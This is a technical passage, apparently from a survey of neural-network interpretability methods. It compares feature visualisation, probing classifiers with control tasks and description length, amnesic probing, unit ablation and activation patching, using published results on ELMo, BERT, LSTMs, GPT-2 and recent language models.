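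A visualisation could reasonably differ from photographs in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges. But the low scores extend to the middle layers, where one would expect a picture of a cat to activate the units for parts of cats.

The check has a weakness, because its zero point comes from comparing photographs with other photographs, while synthetic images differ from all photographs in general ways, such as colour and repetition. These differences lower s_vis whether or not the visualisation contains anything specific to cats. Comparing the cat visualisation with photographs of aeroplanes as well would separate the two effects. If the visualisation resembled the cat photographs more than the aeroplane photographs, it would contain something about how the network recognises cats, even if its score were 0.

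This may also be why the people tested by Borowski and colleagues could often use synthetic images to predict which photograph activates a unit. A synthetic image can give a useful hint about a unit even if the network processes that image in an unusual way. Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis, and they suggest that anyone who proposes a new kind should run their check on it.

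### A repair based on photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) changed the goal of the search from finding the image that activates a unit most to finding one that produces a realistic spread of activations in several layers. For each pattern detector in these layers, the program sorts the activations from all positions in the synthetic image and compares them with a sorted list from reference photographs. It then adjusts the pixels to reduce the squared differences between the lists. Repeating a cat's eye across the image would produce too many high activations, so the program avoids it.

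The reference photographs for a class are a random selection from that class. For a unit inside the network, they are the image patches that activate it most. Since these patches may all share a background, such as grass, the program can also weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit.

Görgün and colleagues tested whether ResNet-50 and CLIP could recognise the visualised class. ResNet-50 was the network under study here, and CLIP is a separate model that matches images with descriptions.

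| Images shown | ResNet-50 recognises the class | CLIP recognises the class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |
| Standard feature visualisation | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO, an improved version from 2023 | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion, which also uses activation statistics | 100.0% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |

The standard method's 21.3% is surprising, because the program created each of those images to activate one class unit. It fits the finding that ordinary visualisations take an unusual path through the network. People also recognised VITAL's images more easily. When 58 participants described visualisations in their own words, their descriptions of VITAL's images were closest to the correct class.

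Images that are easy to recognise may still misrepresent the unit. VITAL's basic procedure for a class chooses photographs by their label and matches activations in the layers before the last one, so it doesn't use the class unit. If someone rewired the last layer so that the cat unit responded to dogs, the procedure would still draw a cat. For units inside the network, the choice of reference photographs does depend on the unit's activation, so a circuit like the one with feathers and donuts would probably not work against VITAL. However, the reference photographs alone would already have shown the feathers. A good score on the check by Geirhos and colleagues would not be independent evidence, because VITAL is designed to reproduce the activations of photographs.

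### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to separate what a hidden state represents from what a diagnostic classifier learns by itself. They studied ELMo, a recurrent language model that turns each word into a word vector, then uses two more layers to compute hidden states that depend on the rest of the sentence. The real task was to predict a word's part of speech from its hidden state, choosing among 45 tags such as "plural noun".

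The *control task* assigns a random tag to each distinct word and uses it wherever the word occurs. In the real task, "run" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it might be a preposition every time. The tags are drawn in proportion to their real frequencies, so neither task is much easier to guess. The control tags follow no rule, so a classifier can only do well by recognising each word from its hidden state and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

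| Classifier on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to ten weighted sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The two classifiers' accuracies on the real tags are almost identical, so these alone give no reason to prefer either one. But the classifier with 1,000 hidden units, which has about 1.07 million weights compared with about 46,000 for the linear one, also learned nearly all of the random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Even the linear classifier learned 71.2% of the random tags, so using a linear model doesn't rule out memorisation.

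Part of the difference in accuracy between the two tasks comes from words that don't appear in the training sentences, rather than from the hidden states. A classifier can often work out the real tags of these words but has no way to predict their control tags. This limits control accuracy and slightly raises the selectivity of every classifier.

The larger classifier also often labelled the word "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct label was singular. The linear classifier made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger classifier detected the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself, rather than finding the combination in ELMo.

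On a harder task, the comparison is less clear. Hewitt and Liang also trained classifiers to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. In the control version, each word in the vocabulary always points to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A classifier with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative. A simpler classifier, which only multiplies pairs of activations and takes a weighted sum of the products, had a selectivity of 6.6 but an accuracy of only 89.0%. It isn't clear from selectivity alone whether the 3.3-point difference in accuracy comes from information that ELMo represents in a form the simpler classifier can't extract, or from the larger classifier's own learning.

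The usual remedy for overly powerful classifiers was dropout, which switches off random parts of a classifier during training, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity. Reducing the number of hidden units worked better. For parts of speech, so did training on fewer sentences.

### Which layer represents parts of speech better?

Several studies had found that ELMo's first layer gives slightly better accuracy for parts of speech than its second. Selectivity reverses the order. Hewitt and Liang also included a network with random weights on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. These are the results for the linear classifier:

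| Hidden states | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

A classifier is hardly more accurate at predicting parts of speech from ELMo's second layer than from a random network. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that knowing a word's identity helps the classifier guess its part of speech, and the identity is easier to recover from the random network and ELMo's first layer. The classifier gets less of this help from the second layer and still does nearly as well, so it probably relies more on something ELMo has learned about grammar.

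This is plausible, but it doesn't mean the second layer represents parts of speech better, because a layer can gain selectivity by making individual words harder to identify. The second layer's control accuracy is 6.0 points lower and its accuracy on the real tags is 0.6 points lower, so its selectivity is 5.4 points higher.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, used this dependence on the hidden states to argue against control tasks. They worked with GPT-2, a transformer language model with 12 layers, and compared two diagnostic classifiers with a method that needs no classifier. This method keeps GPT-2's weights fixed and learns a series of vectors to put in front of the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. They tried all three on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with every weight randomly reset.

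| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: control task | Random GPT-2: real tags | Random GPT-2: control task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Classifier with hidden units | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

The learned prompt has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, 19.8, which should mean that it learns the most by itself. But on the random network it barely beats the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, so it appears to learn the least. Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that only the classifier can be responsible for accuracy on random labels. Control accuracy should then be the same whichever network the hidden states come from, but for the classifier with hidden units it fell from 69.6% to 45.7%.

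The objection is correct but limited. A hidden state can't contain the random tags, but it can contain the word, which a classifier can use to look up the tag. Hewitt and Liang used the same fact to explain the difference between ELMo's layers, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Control tasks still work well for choosing between two classifiers on the same hidden states. They are much less suitable for ranking layers or networks, because a difference in selectivity may reflect how easily a classifier can identify the words rather than the property.

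### Untrained networks as a baseline

One can also randomise the network instead of the labels. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) compared LSTMs trained on different tasks, such as translation and predicting words, with an untrained one that had random weights. They trained classifiers with a hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict parts of speech and *supertags*, 1,327 more detailed labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

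When Zhang and Bowman used all of the roughly 50,000 labelled sentences, the untrained LSTM was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. When they used 1% of the sentences, the untrained LSTM fell below all the trained models. It also did worse than giving each word its most frequent tag, which is right 62.3% of the time for supertags. With the smaller set, the best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

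They suspected that an untrained LSTM passes on the neighbouring words almost unprocessed, and that a classifier with enough data can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state. The classifiers did better with hidden states from the untrained network than with those from any trained one. Training therefore seems to replace some information about exact words with information about their grammatical role, which a classifier can learn to use from far fewer examples.

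Comparison with an untrained network is as useful for diagnostic classifiers as it was for the t-SNE plots of handwritten digits, but the untrained network's accuracy varies between experiments. Hewitt and Liang's random network, which kept its trained word vectors, reached 96.3% on parts of speech, while the random GPT-2, which did not keep them, never got above 47.9%. The classifiers, architectures and amount of training also differed. Researchers who use this baseline should therefore say exactly which weights they made random.

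### Counting bits instead of mistakes

The results with 1% of the data suggest measuring the effort a classifier requires as well as its accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, do this by treating the labels as a message. Suppose Alice has the hidden states and the labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. The *description length* is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label.

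In the simpler of their two versions, Alice sends the labels in blocks. Bob can't predict anything in the first block, so each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to shorten the next one. They train it again on everything sent so far, and so on until the end. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁),

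where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, yᵢ₊₁ stands for the correct labels in block i + 1, and pᵢ is the probability that a classifier trained on the first i blocks assigns to them. Voita and Titov start with a block of 0.1% of the data and roughly double the amount each time.

If a property is easy to extract from the hidden states, the classifier soon predicts it well, and the later blocks take very few bits to encode. In a control task, every new word has an unpredictable tag, which takes several bits to encode the first time the word appears, no matter how much the classifier has learned about other words.

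Their other version sends the classifier's weights along with the labels, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values don't matter. It gave the following results for ELMo, in thousands of bits. The accuracies come from an ordinary classifier with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real / control | Description length: real / control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word vectors | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 |
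| First layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 |

On the word vectors, the classifier was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. This makes sense because a word vector is the same in every sentence, so it identifies the word but not its role. The description length still shows that the real tags are easier to learn. The method also removes unnecessary units from the classifier. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, it kept 33 and 49 for the real tags but 214 and 137 for the random ones.

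Description length also depended less than accuracy on the classifier's settings. In eight of ten settings, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. This matters because researchers usually don't know the best setting for a new property.

Encoding the real tags takes 85,000 bits with ELMo's first layer and 103,000 with its second, so the first layer ranks higher, as it does by accuracy. The second layer ranks higher only when one compares each result with its control task, a comparison that has the weakness Li and colleagues identified. Description length is a good candidate for the measure of "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues asked for, and it supports the older ranking.

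An untrained baseline is still needed when measuring description length. Voita and Titov replaced the weights above ELMo's word vectors with random ones and repeated the measurement on seven tasks. For parts of speech, this time on a different dataset, encoding the labels took 483,000 bits with the word vectors, 273,000 with the random network's first layer and 209,000 with the trained network's first layer. More than three quarters of the improvement over the word vectors was therefore possible without training those layers. In one comparison, which used the second layer to decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing, the random network even had the shorter description length, although the block-by-block version of the measurement gave the trained network the shorter one.

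### Decoding a property that is useless

A trained network may represent a property more clearly than any of these baselines would and still not need it. To test this, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They chose training data in which a particular property could not help. From 392,702 sentence pairs, they selected 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, a network gains nothing by representing it. The researchers did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects.

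They then froze the networks and trained diagnostic classifiers on separate sentences in which the property did vary. For comparison, they trained other networks on equally large random samples of the original pairs. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for an LSTM that reads sentences in both directions and averages its hidden states. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Property | Ready-made word vectors: varied / constant in training | Random word vectors at the start: varied / constant in training |
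| --- | --- | --- |
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9% / 82.8% | 63.8% / 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% / 78.8% | 68.5% / 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% / 75.5% | 63.9% / 63.8% |

Whether the property could help during training made almost no difference, but the word vectors made a much larger one. The networks in the middle column began with vectors that an earlier program had learned from a large collection of text, and much of the information about tense evidently came from those vectors. The classifiers can't have got this result by memorising words, because the words that carried the property in their training sentences did not appear in their test sentences.

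Ravichander and colleagues used a parser to select sentences by tense, but its labels agreed with those of an existing test collection only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences were probably included. They therefore also created an artificial task in which they controlled everything. The network receives two strings of the letters a and b and has to determine whether they start with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c somewhere after the first letter in a randomly chosen half of the strings. The c is irrelevant to the answer, but a diagnostic classifier could detect it from the hidden state with accuracy well above chance.

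Ravichander and colleagues write that networks learn to encode such properties incidentally. But encoding the c may not require any learning. Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM retained neighbouring words better than trained ones did, so a network may keep the c because nothing in training makes it discard the information. The effect of size fits this explanation, since a large hidden state has room for information that the network doesn't need. When Ravichander and colleagues reduced the hidden state from 600 units towards 10, the network still solved its task, but the c became harder to decode.

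They conclude that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, since a network can't rely on something it doesn't represent. But *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises a survey by Belinkov, one of the three, as saying that a negative result is weak evidence, because it only shows that a linear classifier can't decode the property at one particular place. The toy example with two units supports the survey, since a linear classifier failed even though the hidden state determined whether a and b differ. A negative result is informative only if more flexible classifiers, trained on enough data, also fail.

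### Controls for current language models

Planting a useless property in the training data of a large language model would be expensive, but researchers can also control what they put into the classifier. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports three such controls for five language models given descriptions of social situations. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. Classifiers given only 64 random combinations of the units generally did worse than the main ones. The most demanding control used only how often each word occurred in the description. In some models and layers, the main classifiers did no better than this control, so their accuracy there is no evidence that the hidden states contain more than the wording of the text.

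Shuffled labels are a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's random tags. Even a very powerful classifier will score at chance on new examples with shuffled labels. This control can therefore detect an error in the experiment, such as test examples that leaked into the training set, but it cannot measure how much a classifier memorises about words.

*Excess Separability* examines how to detect test questions that a language model has already seen in training. Surface differences are a particular risk here, because the classifier compares hidden states for two sets of questions that may differ in topic or style. The paper proposes two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences alone. Only accuracy above that of both controls would count as evidence that the model had seen the questions.

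Researchers can sometimes find material in which a property should be absent. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examines whether language models plan ahead, for example by choosing a rhyme before writing the line. Its negative control used linear classifiers to predict later words of ordinary text from a single hidden state. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead (a token is a word or part of one) it was indistinguishable from that of guessing by word frequency in all three models. A classifier that can predict a rhyme over a longer distance would be finding something unusual. But ordinary text has many possible next words, and the classifiers were trained on only 1,000 sequences, so they may have missed information that more data would have revealed.

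In a positive control, by contrast, the property is certain to be present. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) builds on experiments by Long and colleagues, who instructed language models to answer truthfully or to give wrong answers. Linear classifiers could decode the instructed answer in both cases, with the best results around layer 14 in one model and layer 21 in another. Because the prompt contained the instruction, a failure to decode the answer would have cast doubt on the method. The classifiers' success shows that the method can detect an instructed answer, but not that it could detect a lie the model told without being asked to.

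### How the two failures differ

Each method can be tried on the case where the other failed. A diagnostic classifier trained on photographs to detect feathers or donuts from the activation of unit A will detect feathers and do poorly on donuts. This result is correct, because the classifier learns from the same kind of input that the network normally processes. Unit A does respond to synthetic donuts, so the donut picture is not exactly false, but nobody who uses the network on photographs will encounter that behaviour.

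Visualisation doesn't help with the useless letter, because even if a scatter plot showed a clear group of strings containing a c, that group would also be irrelevant to the network's answer. A diagnostic classifier attaches a percentage to the irrelevant information, which can make it look more important than it is.

Feature visualisation could have an advantage in detecting the silent units. No photograph activates them, so a classifier trained on photographs cannot detect them. A search that creates its own inputs did activate them, which is why the visualisations changed. If a network had a harmful response to some rare input, such a search might find it, while a classifier would need examples of that input. But it would be difficult to tell the image that reveals this response from the other strange images the search produces.

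Researchers can detect the donut error by comparing the picture with real photographs. Comparing accuracies is not enough for the letter c, because the hidden state does contain the information. Researchers would have to change that part of the hidden state and see whether the network's answer changes.

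## Whether the network uses what was seen or decoded

Whether a network uses a property depends on what its later weights do with the hidden state. Neither a scatter plot nor a diagnostic classifier tests this. An *intervention* can test it more directly, because researchers change the hidden state while the network is processing an input, and the later weights then compute the output from the changed state.

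In the toy example, the hidden state had two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b. Suppose the network's output is h₁ + h₂, which equals 2a. A linear classifier can still decode b perfectly, and a plot shows b. Adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 1 from h₂ switches b from 0 to 1 without changing a. The output stays the same, so the network doesn't use b. Adding 1 to both units switches a from 0 to 1 and raises the output by 2.

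In a real network, researchers first have to decide what to change. A diagnostic classifier suggests a direction, while visual inspection usually suggests a single unit.

### Nudging the number of a subject

Giulianelli and colleagues studied how an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units makes verbs agree with their subjects. The model passes a test sentence if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. Agreement is hardest when a noun of the opposite number, called an *attractor*, stands between the subject and the verb.

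They trained classifiers to predict the verb's number from different parts of the LSTM. Accuracy for the second layer's memory vector averaged 91% on sentences the LSTM got right and 65% on those it got wrong. To find where the information was lost, they trained a separate classifier at each word from the subject to the verb and tested it at all the others. In the sentences the LSTM got wrong, accuracy fell below chance after the attractor. But at the subject and the next word, accuracy was already lower than in the other sentences, so the LSTM had apparently stored the number badly from the start.

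They therefore intervened at the subject. They stopped the LSTM after this word, applied the classifier, and moved the hidden state a small step in the direction that reduced the classifier's error. For a linear classifier with weights w, the step has the form

h ← h + η(y − p)w,

where y is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, p is the classifier's probability for plural, and η is 0.5. If the classifier is already right and confident, the hidden state barely moves. They did this to the hidden state and the memory vector in both layers, then let the LSTM read on.

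Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original test sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense versions with the same grammar. There are only 41 original sentences, so the first increase is from 32 correct sentences to 35. The second is about 18 more correct sentences out of 369, which is better evidence. Before the intervention, the LSTM slightly preferred "suggest" to "suggests" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". Afterwards, the score for "suggests" was almost the same, but the score for "suggest" had clearly dropped.

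The classifier had therefore found a direction that affects the LSTM's choice of verb. A random step of the same length would have been a useful comparison. The procedure tests what the LSTM uses, but it requires the correct answer for each sentence, so it can't correct the LSTM's mistakes on new text.

### Removing a property

One can also remove a property and see whether the network still manages without it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear classifier with weights w for the property and then replace each hidden state h by

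h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w,

which makes the classifier's weighted sum zero. In the toy example, the weights (1, −1) decode b, and the formula turns (a + b, a − b) into (a, a). The property b is gone and the output is still 2a.

In a larger network, other directions may encode the same property. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a new classifier on the changed hidden states, remove its directions too, and repeat until a classifier is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They applied the procedure to the last layer of BERT, which has 768 units, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In their first experiment, BERT could see the word in the input, and it was right 94% of the time before they removed any directions. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions.

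| Property | Classifier's accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy after removing the property | After removing random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
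| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A classifier can find the start and end of phrases from a layer far better than by guessing, but removing that information did not harm the network's performance. The layer therefore contains information that the rest of the network does not use.

Elazar and colleagues go further and conclude that decodability doesn't correlate with importance, since the rank correlation between the classifiers' accuracy and the damage was close to zero. But the correlation depends on how one measures decodability. Guessing the most common label is right 86.1% of the time for types of name but only 11.4% for grammatical relations. Ranking the properties by the classifier's improvement over guessing gives a correlation of 0.77 with the damage. With only six properties, neither correlation is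 reliable.

The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because the procedure removed nearly the whole hidden state and removing random directions was almost as harmful. The evidence for parts of speech is much stronger. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word so that BERT had to guess it from context, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. For example, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", as one would expect if it had lost information about the missing word's part of speech.

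They also removed properties from earlier layers and then ran the later layers as usual. When words were hidden, removing the 12 tags did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although classifiers could decode the tags accurately only towards the last layers. A property therefore doesn't always matter most in the layer where it is easiest to decode.

### When removal takes too much

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, object that the classifier may rely on more than the property it was trained to find. They prove that this can happen even when the property's own coordinates are enough for perfect accuracy, so that other information cannot make the classifier more accurate. The following four hidden states show how. Suppose that a network's answer depends only on whether the first coordinate, t, is positive, and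 that the second coordinate, c, represents some concept.

| t | c | Concept present? | t after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | no | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | yes | −2 |
| 1 | −3 | no | 2 |

A classifier could detect the concept perfectly from c alone, with its boundary at a distance of 1 from the nearest points. The sum t + c also detects it perfectly, but with a distance of 1.41, so training that maximises the margin, as in the proof, produces the sum. Removing that direction changes t to (t − c)/2, which is zero in the first two rows, where the network can then only guess. If inputs like these make up 80% of the data, its accuracy drops from 100% to 60%. Amnesic probing would therefore wrongly indicate that the network uses the concept.

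Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in real networks. They trained a model to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, using data in which the presence of negation words never varied, so the model had no reason to rely on them. They then removed "negation" from its hidden states, using data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to different degrees. Whenever the two were correlated at all, the model's accuracy eventually fell to chance. In two tasks with tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

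Elazar and colleagues tried to rule out such damage. After removing a property, they gave BERT the correct labels for it and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered for every property except grammatical relations, and they took this recovery as evidence that the removal had been specific. But the four-point example also passes this test. Adding 1 to the new t when the concept is present, and subtracting 1 when it is absent, restores the correct sign in every row. The label makes up for the lost task information because the two are correlated.

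This objection weakens the evidence from properties whose removal harms performance, but not the result for phrase boundaries, whose removal did no harm. Barez and colleagues warn about the opposite mistake. If performance doesn't change, the network may still have used the information and have other ways to get it. This is a serious concern in a middle layer, but in BERT's last layer hardly any computation remains to replace what was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggest, however, that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

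### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, took the same LSTM as Giulianelli and colleagues and set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. They tested it on constructed sentences such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy". Only two units were consistently essential in the difficult cases, each for only one grammatical number. Accuracy with a singular subject and a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2% without unit 988, and accuracy with a plural subject and a singular attractor fell from 92.0% to 48.0% without unit 776.

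The constructed sentences were needed to find both unit 776 and unit 988. On test sentences from ordinary text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

Lakretz and colleagues then plotted the gates of these two units. At the subject, the forget gate clears the unit's memory cell and the input gate lets the number in. Over the next few words, the input gate stays nearly closed and the forget gate stays open, so the attractor can't overwrite the number. The output gate opens just before the verb. Such plots would have been little use for finding two units among 1,300, but once ablation has found the units, the plots show in detail how they work. The weights from both units to the output layer also have opposite effects on singular and plural verb forms.

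In sentences without an attractor or a long distance between subject and verb, removing any single unit made hardly any difference. The LSTM must still use the subject's number in these sentences, so Lakretz and colleagues suspected a distributed code and trained a linear classifier on all the units except 776 and 988. They measured how well it ranked plural subjects above singular ones by its *AUC*, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a random one and 0 for a fully reversed one. The classifier worked well for a few words, but its AUC dropped to zero around the attractor because the other units had switched to the number of the most recent noun.

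Intervening on one unit at a time would have missed this distributed code. Trying all pairs would take 844,350 tests, and a code may involve more than two units. A classifier can be used to find a candidate combination of units without this search.

The two number units also need a signal for when the main verb is due. In a separate analysis, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure and found that unit 1150 signals when a phrase separates the subject from its verb. This unit has strong connections to the number units. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) adds that the unit's activation followed the main dependency consistently across different types of sentence.

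### Does a clear meaning make a unit important?

Units 776 and 988 are easy to interpret and important, but Lakretz and colleagues chose them for their importance. People who browse visualisations choose units because they are easy to interpret. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others in image networks. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of images with

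class selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. (This has nothing to do with the selectivity of a diagnostic classifier.) A unit that averages 8 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.6.

They then set units to zero and measured the damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between class selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a large network for ordinary photographs, removing selective units did no more harm than removing the others.

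Class selectivity is only one way a unit can be interpretable. A unit that detects wheels would have a clear meaning but respond to cars, lorries and bicycles, which would lower its selectivity score. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not test such features. Redundancy may also hide the importance of some units, as it did for the easy sentences in the LSTM. Still, the fact that a unit's top images are all cats does not show that the unit is important.

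They also found that networks that do well on new images depend less on single units. Among 200 networks with the same design, the five that did best on new images tolerated the loss of units better than the five that did worst. Single-unit ablation may therefore reveal less about networks that do well on new images, which are the ones people most want to understand.

### Labels that come from interventions

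Researchers studying current language models often copy hidden states from one run into another, which is called *patching*. According to Barez and colleagues, removing information tests whether the network needs it, while patching tests whether supplying it is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers can patch a whole hidden state or only the part that a diagnostic classifier uses.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used the outcomes of patching as labels for a classifier. They gave two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, and another, the direct prompt, asked for the answer alone. They saved the hidden state at every token of the reasoning and substituted each one for the last hidden state of the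 direct prompt. They called a saved state *recovering* if the model then answered correctly and *failed* if it did not. On average, 17% of the states were recovering in LLaMA and 28% in Qwen.

Linear classifiers could distinguish hidden states that recover the answer from those that don't on new questions, with an average AUC of 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen. But states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often, so a classifier might have detected only a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted control tasks to check this. In one control, all states at the same position received the same random label. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. The average AUC was about 0.6 in the first control and 0.55 or less in the second, so position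 explains only a small part of the result.

They then built a direction for each question from the average of its recovering states, c⁺, and the average of its failed states, c⁻. Before the model began to answer the direct prompt, they turned its last hidden state z to point along d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻ without changing its length:

z ← ‖z‖ d / ‖d‖

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
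| Direct prompt, unchanged | 46% | 52% |
| Chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Turned along the question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| Turned towards the question's failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Turned along the average d of the task | 46% | 50% |

The failed states are a good comparison because they come from the same reasoning and the same layer. Turning the hidden state towards them made the answers much worse, so the improvement doesn't come from turning it towards just any state from that reasoning.

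However, the 85% is not surprising. The recovering states are by definition those that made the model answer the same question correctly when inserted at the same place, so one would expect their average to often do the same. Mehrafarin and Konstas acknowledge that finding each direction requires knowing the correct answer. When they trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy did not improve.

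It's also unclear what the directions represent. When the correct answer in a yes-or-no task is "yes", the recovering states are the ones that make the model say it, so their average may represent little more than that word. Directions for "yes" and "no" would largely cancel out in an average over the task, which would fit the last row of the table. The models also answered some simple tasks within two or three tokens. But in arithmetic tasks they wrote out short calculations first, so the direction seems to do more there than supply a finished answer.

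The study also shows a problem with using a classifier's weights as the direction of an intervention. Suppose one unit contains a signal plus noise, s + n, and another contains only the noise, n. The best classifier subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the two classes differ only in the first unit. Moving the hidden state along the weights would change both units. In the language models, the cosine between the weights and the difference between the classes' averages was typically 0.2 to 0.3, where 1 would mean the same direction. This is why Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from averages. It also means the steps Giulianelli and colleagues took probably changed more than the subject's number.

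### What an intervention leaves open

An intervention can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and that unusual state may itself cause the damage. The replacement value also matters, as Morcos and colleagues found that setting a unit to its average activation did more harm than setting it to zero. In the study by Mehrafarin and Konstas, turning the hidden state towards the recovering average a single time raised accuracy to at least 80%, but doing so at every generated token lowered it to 6%.

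A successful intervention doesn't show how the network normally produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues point out that adding a vector to a hidden state may affect several properties at once, or produce the desired output through a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. The LSTM's number units are better understood than most because Lakretz and colleagues also plotted the gates and examined the output weights, which let them trace grammatical number from the subject to the verb.

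Whether a network appears to use a property also depends on which output is measured. Besides the residual stream, Fedzechkina and colleagues examined the scores that their vision-language models gave to possible next words when answering yes-or-no questions. The scores for "yes" and "no" contained mostly information that affects the answer, such as how noisy the image was. From more of the scores, classifiers could also decode the size and material of the object the question was about, which the prompt had not mentioned, and to some extent the properties of other objects. Removing information about an object's material from the hidden state might therefore change the scores of other words but not the yes-or-no answer. A researcher who looked only at the answer would then conclude that the model doesn't use the material.

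## Both methods on one large model: counting characters in a line

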